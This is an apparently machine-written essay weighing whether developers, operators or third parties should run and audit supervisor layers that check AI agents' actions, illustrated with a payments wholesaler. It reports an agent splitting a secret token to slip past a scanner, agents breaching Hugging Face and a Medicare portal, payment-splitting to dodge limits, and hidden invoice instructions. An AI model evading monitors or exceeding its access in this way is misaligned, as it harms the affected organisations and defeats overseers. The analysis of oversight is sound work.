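# Who should own and audit the supervisor layer of an AI agent: developer, operator or third party

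## What a supervisor layer does and who can own it

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, for example to send emails, edit records, run commands or make payments. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and includes a system only if it works with little human oversight, pursues a high-level goal through several steps, changes things outside the conversation, and handles loosely specified tasks. An agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

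A supervisor layer is software, often backed by staff, that checks what an agent is about to do and can allow the action, block it, change it or escalate it to a person. Blocking, changing or escalating an action is an intervention. The supervisor only limits what the agent can do and does not retrain its model.

Several organisations have a stake in that layer. The developer builds the agent or the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so the agent developer and the model developer are often different companies. The operator is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business. EU law calls it the deployer and gives it duties of its own. A third party neither built the agent nor uses it, and might either run the supervisor or audit it.

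In a hypothetical case, a building-materials wholesaler pays its vendors through an accounts-payable agent. The wholesaler is the operator, an accounting-software company is the agent developer, and an AI laboratory is the model developer. A security company with no part in the agent or the model offers to run the supervisor, which would make it the outside supplier. In one month the agent proposes 50,000 payments. The supervisor allows 49,000, blocks 800 and escalates 200 to the wholesaler's finance staff, so it intervenes in 2% of payments.

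Some organisations already give agents this kind of authority. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a December survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, found that 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 41% let them make or approve material business decisions, while 52% monitor most or all of their agents live. Almost all reported an agent problem or near miss within the year, though the survey did not measure severity and counted wrong actions that a control stopped in time. In October, Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reported that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls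 need to work better* (2026), 37% of 3,600 managers said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

All of this is self-reported, and EY sells advice on such controls. Research by PYMNTS, a publisher of payments news, suggests more caution. It found that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories, and just 20% would let them complete tasks, with approval or alone. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so their results should not be averaged. Together, they suggest to me that only a minority of organisations, perhaps one in five, still give agents authority to move money, and that many of those have not settled who watches the agent.

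### One payment, from proposal to log

Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads an emailed invoice for $18,400 from a maker of roof tiles. It proposes a payment through a structured request naming the payee, bank account, amount and invoice number. The request may be well formed but unauthorised. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), a study of the software that sits between agents and their tools, treats form and authority as separate matters. In its account, the agent proposes an action, and the layer that executes it must decide whether anyone authorised it.

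The payment waits while the supervisor checks it. The vendor changed its bank details last week, and the wholesaler requires a person to review any payment above $10,000 to a recently changed account. The supervisor therefore escalates the payment to a clerk, who calls the vendor on the number already on file, confirms the new account and releases the payment.

Microsoft (2026) demonstrates a similar case rather than reporting a real incident. A finance agent built in the company's Copilot Studio processes every email sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker sends an apparent invoice containing hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents and email back the results. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends the proposed query, the outputs of earlier steps and the context of the email to Microsoft Defender, a security product, which blocks the search. The security team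 receives an alert, and administrators can find the blocked step in an activity history.

A supervisor can do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), a design from the vendor Kamiwaza, adds six other responses: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an action already taken. For instance, a supervisor could cut the tile payment to the amount on the purchase order or hold it until the goods arrive. Tallam also argues that checking requests one at a time is not enough, because a series of permitted steps can add up to something nobody permitted. If the agent splits the $18,400 payment into two of $9,200, both are allowed because each is under the $10,000 limit.

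Copilot Studio gives an outside checker one second to answer. If no answer comes in that time, the agent goes ahead by default, though an administrator can choose to block the action instead. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* describes a general risk that remains after approval, which is that a tool can return an ambiguous response and a retry can repeat the effect. The wholesaler could then pay for the same tiles twice.

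The last step is to record in the intervention log what the agent proposed, what the supervisor decided, under which rule, and what happened next. The log also includes actions the supervisor allowed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or rewrote a blocked message. Keeping fuller records need not slow the agent much. Aegis, a checking system described in the paper, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call while recording the tool, its inputs, its output, the time and the decision.

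Someone might also alter those entries afterwards. One partial safeguard is an independent record, such as the wholesaler's bank statement, written by a system that neither the agent nor the party under audit controls.

### Rules, models and people

The simplest way for a supervisor to judge a request is to apply a fixed rule. *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may operate, for refunds of $500 or less. AWS's gateway sits between the agent and the tool, checks each request, and blocks any that no rule permits. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and an auditor can read them, but they can still be wrong. The code in the refund example permits only amounts *under* $500, so John could not refund exactly $500, even though the stated requirement allows it.

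Rules also cover only what their author foresaw, which is the main reason for using a second AI model as judge. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* calls such systems guardian agents and argues that people alone cannot keep up with the volume. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one example, a classifier that checks the commands proposed by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot sway the verdict with a persuasive excuse. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. If the judge shares a weakness with the agent's model, both can miss the same violation for the same reason (a common-cause miss).

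The evidence for human review as a safe fallback is weaker than one might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research firm inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. But the decline over a session is consistent with what Anthropic sees among real users, who approve 97% of approval prompts. The wholesaler's clerks have a much lighter load, about ten escalations per working day, and they can telephone the vendor.

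Real supervisors combine these methods. Claude Code uses a fixed list to allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a classifier. It turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### The two errors

A supervisor can err by allowing an action that breaks the rules, called a missed violation, or by stopping an action that follows them, called a wrongful block. The missed violation rate is the share of all violations that the supervisor allows, and the wrongful block rate is the share of all actions that follow the rules that it stops.

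Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other because proper and improper actions can look alike at the moment of decision. A vendor that has changed banks and a fraudster posing as that vendor send much the same email. A supervisor that blocks every payment to a changed account stops the fraudster but delays payment to many honest vendors, and loosening that rule lets some fraudsters through.

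Anthropic published figures that measure this tradeoff. Its classifier starts with a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, then checks the flagged actions again more slowly. The second check clears many wrongly flagged actions but also lets some dangerous ones through. The lower half of the table applies those rates to the wholesaler's month, assuming that 500 of the 50,000 proposed payments break the rules.

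| | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Proper actions blocked (Anthropic's test) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (Anthropic's test) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Wrongful blocks among 49,500 proper payments | about 4,200 | about 200 |
| Missed violations among 500 improper payments | 33 | 85 |

The second look would spare the wholesaler some 4,000 wrongful blocks but miss 52 more violations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which no supervisor can determine from the data. The rates come from coding commands, not payments, and the 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, about nine of which got through.

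A judge with better information can avoid most or all of this trade-off. When Anthropic gave its classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private, the classifier caught about half of the test attacks it had previously missed and lost only about 2% of those it had previously caught. Escalation helps for the same reason, since the clerk on the telephone learns something the software lacked.

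None of this is visible in the wholesaler's monthly totals. An unknown number of the 800 blocks were wrongful, and staff will probably hear about those from unpaid vendors. The missed violations are among the 49,000 payments that went through, which nobody has a reason to check.

### Four powers, and the audit

Owning the supervisor means holding four powers, which can be split among different parties: writing the rules, running the software, overruling its decisions and keeping the log.

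Some products already separate writing the rules from running the software that enforces them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service in which the operator's security and compliance teams write the rules without changing the agent's code, while AWS supplies the enforcement software. Copilot Studio goes further by letting the customer choose who runs the checks. The customer can send each proposed action to a checker it built itself, to Microsoft Defender or to another company's product. The customer's administrators also get logs, which Microsoft suggests they use to judge how well the outside checker performs.

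Developers and customers can also share a single power. Anthropic writes the fixed part of its classifier's instructions, including how to interpret a command and what counts as consent, and customers fill in which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. The power to overrule the classifier is also limited. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

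In the wholesaler's case, four different organisations could hold the four powers. This is one possible division, and not an especially tidy one:

| Power | What it means for the payments | A possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Setting the $10,000 limit and the treatment of changed accounts | Agent developer |
| Running the software | Hosting the checks, updating them, keeping them fast | Outside supplier |
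| Overruling decisions | Releasing a blocked payment, deciding the 200 escalations | Operator |
| Keeping the log | Storing all 50,000 entries and controlling access to them | A separate records company |

Audit is a separate role from all four. In an audit, someone who did not make the supervisor's decisions examines the supervisor and its log. Nian and colleagues distinguish auditing, which is reconstructing and checking what happened, from auditability, which is a system's property of preserving enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to succeed. A party can therefore audit without owning anything, as long as the owners give it access.

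Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows part of this in practice. Anthropic wrote the classifier's core instructions and ran it. Apollo attacked it, shared some of the successful attacks, and after the repairs tested it again on a set Anthropic had never seen. This tested the software but did not examine past decisions. For the wholesaler, an accounting firm could examine past decisions by comparing a sample of the 49,000 allowed payments with the rules and the bank statement. The security company could do the same, but if it also ran the supervisor, it would be checking its own decisions, which is not an audit in this sense.

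## The case for the developer

A developer can observe its own model in ways outsiders cannot, which is the best reason to let it run the supervisor. It also watches the agent work for many customers, can fix a weakness for all of them in one update, and could set a minimum level of protection that no customer can switch off. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described how they supervise their own agents, and their accounts support some of these claims better than others.

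### Access to the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can reveal a purpose that the action conceals. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. After a security scanner detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the model, the model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the complete token never appeared in one piece. A supervisor that checks one command at a time could have allowed every step. The model stated in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner, but it also said so in its comments to the user, which an outside supervisor could have read.

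After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who looks at what happened and decides whether the model may continue.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's roadmap for the agents that Google uses internally. It treats each agent as a possible insider threat. AI systems that Google trusts more review the agent's reasoning, plans and actions and can block a harmful step. This works while the model reasons in visible text. The roadmap also covers future models that might know they are being observed and hide their intentions, or reason without visible text. Google would then have to rely on the model's behaviour and possibly on inspecting its inner workings. If a developer keeps its model private, an outside supplier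 could inspect those inner workings only with the developer's permission.

This argument favours the model developer in particular. In the wholesaler's case, the accounting-software company has no more access to the inside of the laboratory's model than the wholesaler does.

The value of the access today is also unclear, because Anthropic has it and chose not to use it in its Claude Code classifier. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools, the classifier did worse at catching commands that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the longer transcript was harder to read. An outside company that received only the user's messages and the agent's commands could run much the same check. Anthropic considers reading a model's reasoning and checking its actions complementary, since the first can expose a bad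 intention behind harmless-looking actions and the second can catch a model that conceals its reasoning.

### Many customers and one repair

A developer can look for rare failures across far more work than a single operator, who may meet a given kind once a year or never. DeepMind's team ran a prototype monitor over a million coding tasks and had people review the events it escalated. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or went too far in trying to finish the job, and few seem to have involved hostile intent. The team used what it learned to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, another Google agent, which helps the company respond to problems such as accidental data deletion. The prototype reviews actions after they happen, so it could not have stopped any of them. Shah and Flynn accept that delay for low-risk, reversible actions but call for real-time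 blocking where the possible harm is severe.

Anthropic used customers' sessions to compare its classifier with manual approval, a comparison no single customer could have assembled. It had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions under the classifier. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap.

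Repairs can also reach customers quickly. Apollo Research attacked the classifier in a two-week pilot, and Anthropic's repairs cut the miss rate across Apollo's two sets of attacks from 12% to 7%. On 7 August Anthropic announced that, a week later, the classifier would become the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. A developer can also repair the agent itself. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long tasks, and trained its long-running model to remember them better. An outside supplier could only have kept blocking the resulting actions.

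The minimum level of protection is the weakest part of the case in practice. A minimum is needed because customers often remove their own safeguards. By June 2026, about 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Claude Code's auto mode, in which the classifier decides which actions to allow, suspends rules that broad. But a user can leave auto mode, even to run an action that the classifier should never approve, and an administrator can turn it off for a whole organisation. Auto mode is therefore a strict default rather than a minimum, which would have to apply in every mode.

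### How often developers' supervisors err

Of the three developers, only Anthropic has published rates for both missed violations and wrongful blocks. All the figures below are self-reported, including those from tests that involved outsiders.

| Test of Anthropic's classifier | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from Anthropic's own staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real commands that exceeded what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
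| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after repairs | Not stated | 7% missed |

The 17% figure comes closest to ordinary use but is also the least certain. It rests on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused a command or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any violation that nobody noticed. The larger tests give more precise estimates, but they use invented violations. Deliberate data theft may be easier for a classifier to detect than an agent reading "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) slightly too broadly.

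BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test in which auto mode did much worse. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects a command could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 proper actions, or 20%. Some of the misses may have occurred because Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among the actions the classifier did check. The testers used another Claude model to label the actions, with human verification, and they set out to find hard cases, so 81% is no better an estimate of everyday performance than 17%. The gap between the two figures shows how strongly a miss rate depends on who chooses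 the cases. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

A supervisor can also get credit for stopping attacks that the agent would have resisted on its own. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to run 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models in auto mode, which uses a supervisor. But without a supervisor, the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09%, so there was almost nothing left to stop. The results are more informative about OpenAI's supervisor. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the company's Auto-review switched on. Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks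 that would otherwise have succeeded, though OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards that might perform differently.

OpenAI has not published comparable rates for the monitor on its long-running model. The company replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before. It judged all the misconduct they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it does not say how common those were.

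DeepMind names three measures for its supervisors: the share of activity they monitor, the share of misbehaviour they catch, and the time they take to respond. Shah and Flynn give no values for these measures, none of which counts wrongful blocks.

### Two incidents by their dates

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Two incidents in 2026 show how long OpenAI took to notice violations by its own agents, and how long the affected organisations waited to hear about them. One involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the other a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was both developer and operator in each case, because it was running the agents itself for internal training and evaluation.

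| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents acted | 9 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July on its own systems; 20 July for Hugging Face | By 12 August |
| Affected organisation learned of it | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 10 September, when OpenAI sent an email |
| From first action to OpenAI's notice | 11 days | Up to 55 days |
| From first action to OpenAI's notification | 11 days | 84 days |

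Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to the timeline in Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI found an attack on its own systems on 19 July. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July and only then realised that the two were the same incident. It publicly named its models on 21 July. A week later it said that the agents had also entered accounts on four other companies' services and that it would notify the owners.

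OpenAI saw the first warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates an internal security incident to 4 July, five days before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's steps to contain the problem at that point did not fully work.

The Medicare case took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to review past activity, and that OpenAI found the Medicare case in that review and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours after that.

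In OpenAI's defence, neither incident tested a supervisor that it sells to customers. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model that reached the Medicare portal was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

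Even so, OpenAI had every advantage that the case for the developer rests on, including the agents' records and the power to stop them, and it still learned of the breach at Hugging Face after Hugging Face did. On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the breach, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and reported no serious evasion of the new safeguards. That statement covered one model in monitored internal use, while the breach came from an evaluation. How much activity a developer monitors can therefore matter more than how often the monitor errs. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that he did not understand why leading laboratories were not analysing their agents' logs, which he considered a basic part of monitoring.

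The Medicare case also provides the best evidence in the developer's favour. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, which found it by searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs. An outside supervisor without those records would have had little chance of finding it two months later.

Better detection would not have shortened the last 29 days, though. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's reporting framework, published six days after the email, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A supervisor with no stake in the model might have sent the email sooner, but two incidents are too few to establish that.

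OpenAI has since changed its position. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is better to notify people with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The company now says it will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem in its tests and automatically pause work if the problem remains unresolved. It has also added real-time monitoring and reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (The News International, *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*). Reporting within 48 hours is a large improvement on 84 days, but this is a single case under intense public scrutiny.

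### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that a developer that runs the supervisor is judging its own product. OpenAI rated its monitor's misses as low in severity, but one was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. Developers also have a commercial reason to block fewer actions. Anthropic advertises that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and each additional block would reduce that gain. Developers reply that serious accidents hurt them too, and that they can hire outsiders to test their work. Apollo's second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, is a good example. Outside testing addresses doubts about the quality of the test better than doubts about disclosure, because the developer still chooses the tester and decides what to publish. It also doesn't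 remove the risk of common-cause misses.

A developer also does not know the customer's rules, such as the wholesaler's $10,000 limit. Anthropic addresses this by letting customers fill in part of the classifier's instructions. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in which the user is working, so if a customer writes nothing, it does not guess which other systems are safe. This works for rules that a customer can write down in advance, but the classifier also needs the facts to apply them. Anthropic withholds the outputs of tools from its classifier, so a payments supervisor of the same design would receive the proposed payment without the invoice that the agent had read. It could enforce the $10,000 limit if someone told it which accounts had changed, but it could not check whether $18,400 was the right amount for the tiles.

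Supplying those facts strengthens the confidentiality objection. A supervisor that reviews whole sessions could read the wholesaler's prices, suppliers and bank details. The developer can answer that its model already processes most of this material to do the job, whereas an outside supplier would be one more company with a copy. That answer is good for automated checks that discard what they read, but weaker where the developer stores sessions, shows them to staff or uses them to improve its products. Anthropic limited its comparison of customer sessions to accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Requiring consent protects customers, but it also means a developer sees attack patterns only among those who agree, and companies with the most sensitive work may be the least likely to do so.

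The objection that developers cannot supervise their rivals' agents is harder to answer. A developer can check the outward actions of any agent, but it can read internal signals only from its own models. An operator that uses agents from several companies would therefore have several supervisors, each with its own settings and log. It might need only a few, since nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented rely on three model families, but the protection would still be uneven. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attacks succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review in the same scenarios. If the wholesaler used both products, neither developer could close that gap.

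## The case for the operator

The wholesaler could narrow that gap by sending every agent's payment requests through one checkpoint that it controls, so the same $10,000 rule would apply whichever company built the agent. An operator also knows what each payment means for its business. It issues the credentials that agents need to act, so it can withdraw them without asking anyone. But many operators lack the money and staff to run a supervisor well, and an operator that wants more work from its agents can loosen its own rules.

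### What the operator knows and controls

Checking whether $18,400 is the right amount for the roof tiles requires the purchase order, the delivery record and the price the two companies agreed on, all of which are in the wholesaler's own systems. A developer's supervisor could make this check only if the wholesaler sent it those records and kept them current. The wholesaler's staff also know things nobody has written down, such as that this vendor always bills in two parts, so two payments in a week are normal.

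The operator's control of credentials matters even more. An agent can pay a vendor only if someone has given it access to a bank account. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own identity, which may need to be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold, so a clerk who may approve payments up to $5,000 could not authorise an agent to pay $18,400.

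Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make the operator responsible for managing an agent's credentials, including fresh checks when the model inside the agent changes. They also say that credentials should expire and that an agent should not be able to pass them on. Their report on managing the risks of agents is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors.

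An operator that holds the credentials can cut the agent off. The wholesaler could withdraw its access to the bank and leave the agent's other work running. This helps only once somebody notices a problem. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, and Meta has far more engineers than a wholesaler. Stopping an agent also does not recover money it has already sent.

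The third advantage is that an operator can see work that passes between agents from different developers. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, causing other agents to order too much. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent made that mistake, its payments agent would later receive a genuine invoice for goods nobody needed. Every detail of the payment would be correct, so the payments agent's developer would have no reason to object. The wholesaler can see both the order and the payment, although it still has to connect them.

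### How a gateway checks a payment

A gateway is software that sits between an agent and the system it wants to use. It works only if the agent has no other route. The wholesaler would therefore keep its bank credentials in the gateway and give the agent a token that can do nothing except send requests there. The tile payment could then go through these steps:

1. The agent sends a structured request with the payee, bank account, amount and invoice number, along with its token.
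2. The gateway checks which agent sent the request, on whose behalf, and whether the token is still valid.
3. It looks up the payee in the wholesaler's vendor list and compares the account numbers. They match, but the list shows that the vendor changed accounts last week.
4. It compares the $18,400 with the purchase order and the delivery record, and adds it to anything else the vendor has received that week.
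5. Because the account is new and the amount is above $10,000, the gateway looks for a person's approval. It finds none, so it holds the payment and alerts a clerk.
6. The clerk telephones the vendor and approves the payment. The approval covers only this payee, account and amount, so if the agent changes any of them, the checks start again.
7. The gateway sends the payment to the bank under its own credentials, marks the invoice as paid and records the outcome. If the clerk had refused, the gateway would have told the agent why, and no money would have moved.

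The facts in steps 3 and 4 come from the wholesaler's records, not from the agent. A hidden instruction in an invoice can change what the agent requests, but not the vendor list. That protection disappears if the agent can also edit the list, because an attacker could have the agent change the account first and request the payment a week later. IMDA advises organisations not to let agents write to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it.

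The gateway's coverage depends on what the wholesaler connects to it:

| Event | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| A company that is not on the vendor list sends an invoice | Refuses the payment |
| A retry would pay the same invoice twice | Refuses the second payment |
| The agent splits $18,400 into two payments of $9,200 | Holds them only if it adds up payments to each vendor |
| A vendor bills for 400 boxes of tiles and delivers 380 | Holds the payment only if staff recorded the delivery correctly |
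| The agent emails the wholesaler's price list to a stranger | Misses it, unless email also goes through the gateway |
| The agent favours one vendor for a bad reason, with all the paperwork in order | Allows the payment |

The last row shows what the operator loses by having no access to the model's reasoning. For the same reason, a gateway could have missed the token that OpenAI's model disguised. But the operator may lose less than it seems. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision. They also ask agent developers to log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and an operator could read those logs if its suppliers provide them.

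How much this matters probably depends on the job. A fraudulent payment usually has something wrong with the payee, the account or the amount, and a gateway can check all three. A coding agent's commands can have almost any effect, so fixed rules catch less and the agent's reasoning is more useful. In either case, the gateway's log is an independent record for auditing the developer, but not for auditing the operator, who controls the log.

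### What official guidance asks of operators

On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *AI in financial services* (2026). It gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the FCA's supervision of firms and from its AI Lab, which helps firms test new systems. It creates no new requirements. According to *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the publication covers AI that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another product, and the firm is responsible for the results in each case.

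The FCA wants firms to define in advance what triggers an escalation to a person. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), another legal summary, adds that compliance, risk and internal audit teams need enough expertise to challenge an AI system and enough authority to intervene. Firms should not rely too heavily on human intervention, and should consider whether the system itself needs fixing. The FCA also suggests that firms negotiate for notice of model updates. This notice is useful for a gateway because an update could suddenly change what an agent proposes while the rules stay the same.

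In November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need in real time and under stress. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent at all. The guidance does not apply directly to a wholesaler, which is not a financial firm, but the wholesaler's bank might refuse a payment that the wholesaler's gateway had released.

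Singapore's framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents, including agents it buys. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with case studies, some of them on third-party agents and on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. The January text recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which can include high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set.

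IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions. On a strict reading, a clerk would have to review all 50,000 of the wholesaler's payments. But IMDA also describes having a person approve only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, which is close to what the wholesaler does. For monitoring, it advises organisations to start with high-risk activities such as financial transactions and to match the response to the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may justify pausing the agent until someone has investigated. If a supplier's product lacks features such as separate agent identities or logs of tool use, the organisation should consider alternatives or give the agent less to do.

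The Singapore Consensus companion report divides the work of logging among several parties:

| Party | Logging duty |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logs that capture inputs, tool use, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and let users inspect what the agent did for them |
| Operator | Fit the logging to its own business, protect the log from tampering, and use it for alerts and incident response |
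| Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents | Keep the records consistent across agents and organisations |

This division is sensible because the agent's developer can best record the plans the agent rejected, and the operator can best decide which events deserve an alert. It also means an operator with a poor developer will have a poor log, however good its own staff are.

None of this guidance requires the operator to run the supervisor's software. A firm can be responsible for software that another company runs. Bengio and colleagues say only that monitoring must run independently of the agent, and they accept that the developer might build it, a cloud platform might provide it, or someone else might operate it. The guidance therefore supports operator control of rules, thresholds and credentials more strongly than control of the software. US securities rules go further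 by requiring broker-dealers to control their own limits on trading orders. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some of their principles than for others, so official agreement should not count as proof that the recommended controls work.

### Cost and staffing

Srikumar and Nguyen doubt that most companies can do what this guidance assumes. They consider a bank that uses agents to verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents, storing and processing the records would become impractically expensive. The records would also be spread across several companies that do not share them.

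Checking actions with a second AI model increases computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for model outputs at first added 23% to these costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on whatever looked risky. These figures are only a rough guide, because those classifiers do a different job from a payments supervisor and few operators have Anthropic's engineers. The wholesaler's fixed checks are mostly database lookups, which should cost far less.

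Staff are likely to be the larger expense. The table below assumes that a clerk works 160 hours a month and spends ten minutes on each payment that the gateway has stopped or escalated and two minutes on each routine one.

| What clerks review | Payments a month | Hours | Full-time clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated payments | 200 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Escalated and blocked payments | 1,000 | 167 | 1.0 |
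| 5% of payments, if the rules escalated that many | 2,500 | 417 | 2.6 |
| Every payment, at two minutes each | 50,000 | 1,667 | 10.4 |

The wholesaler can afford the first row and probably the second. By the fourth, the agent may be saving little labour.

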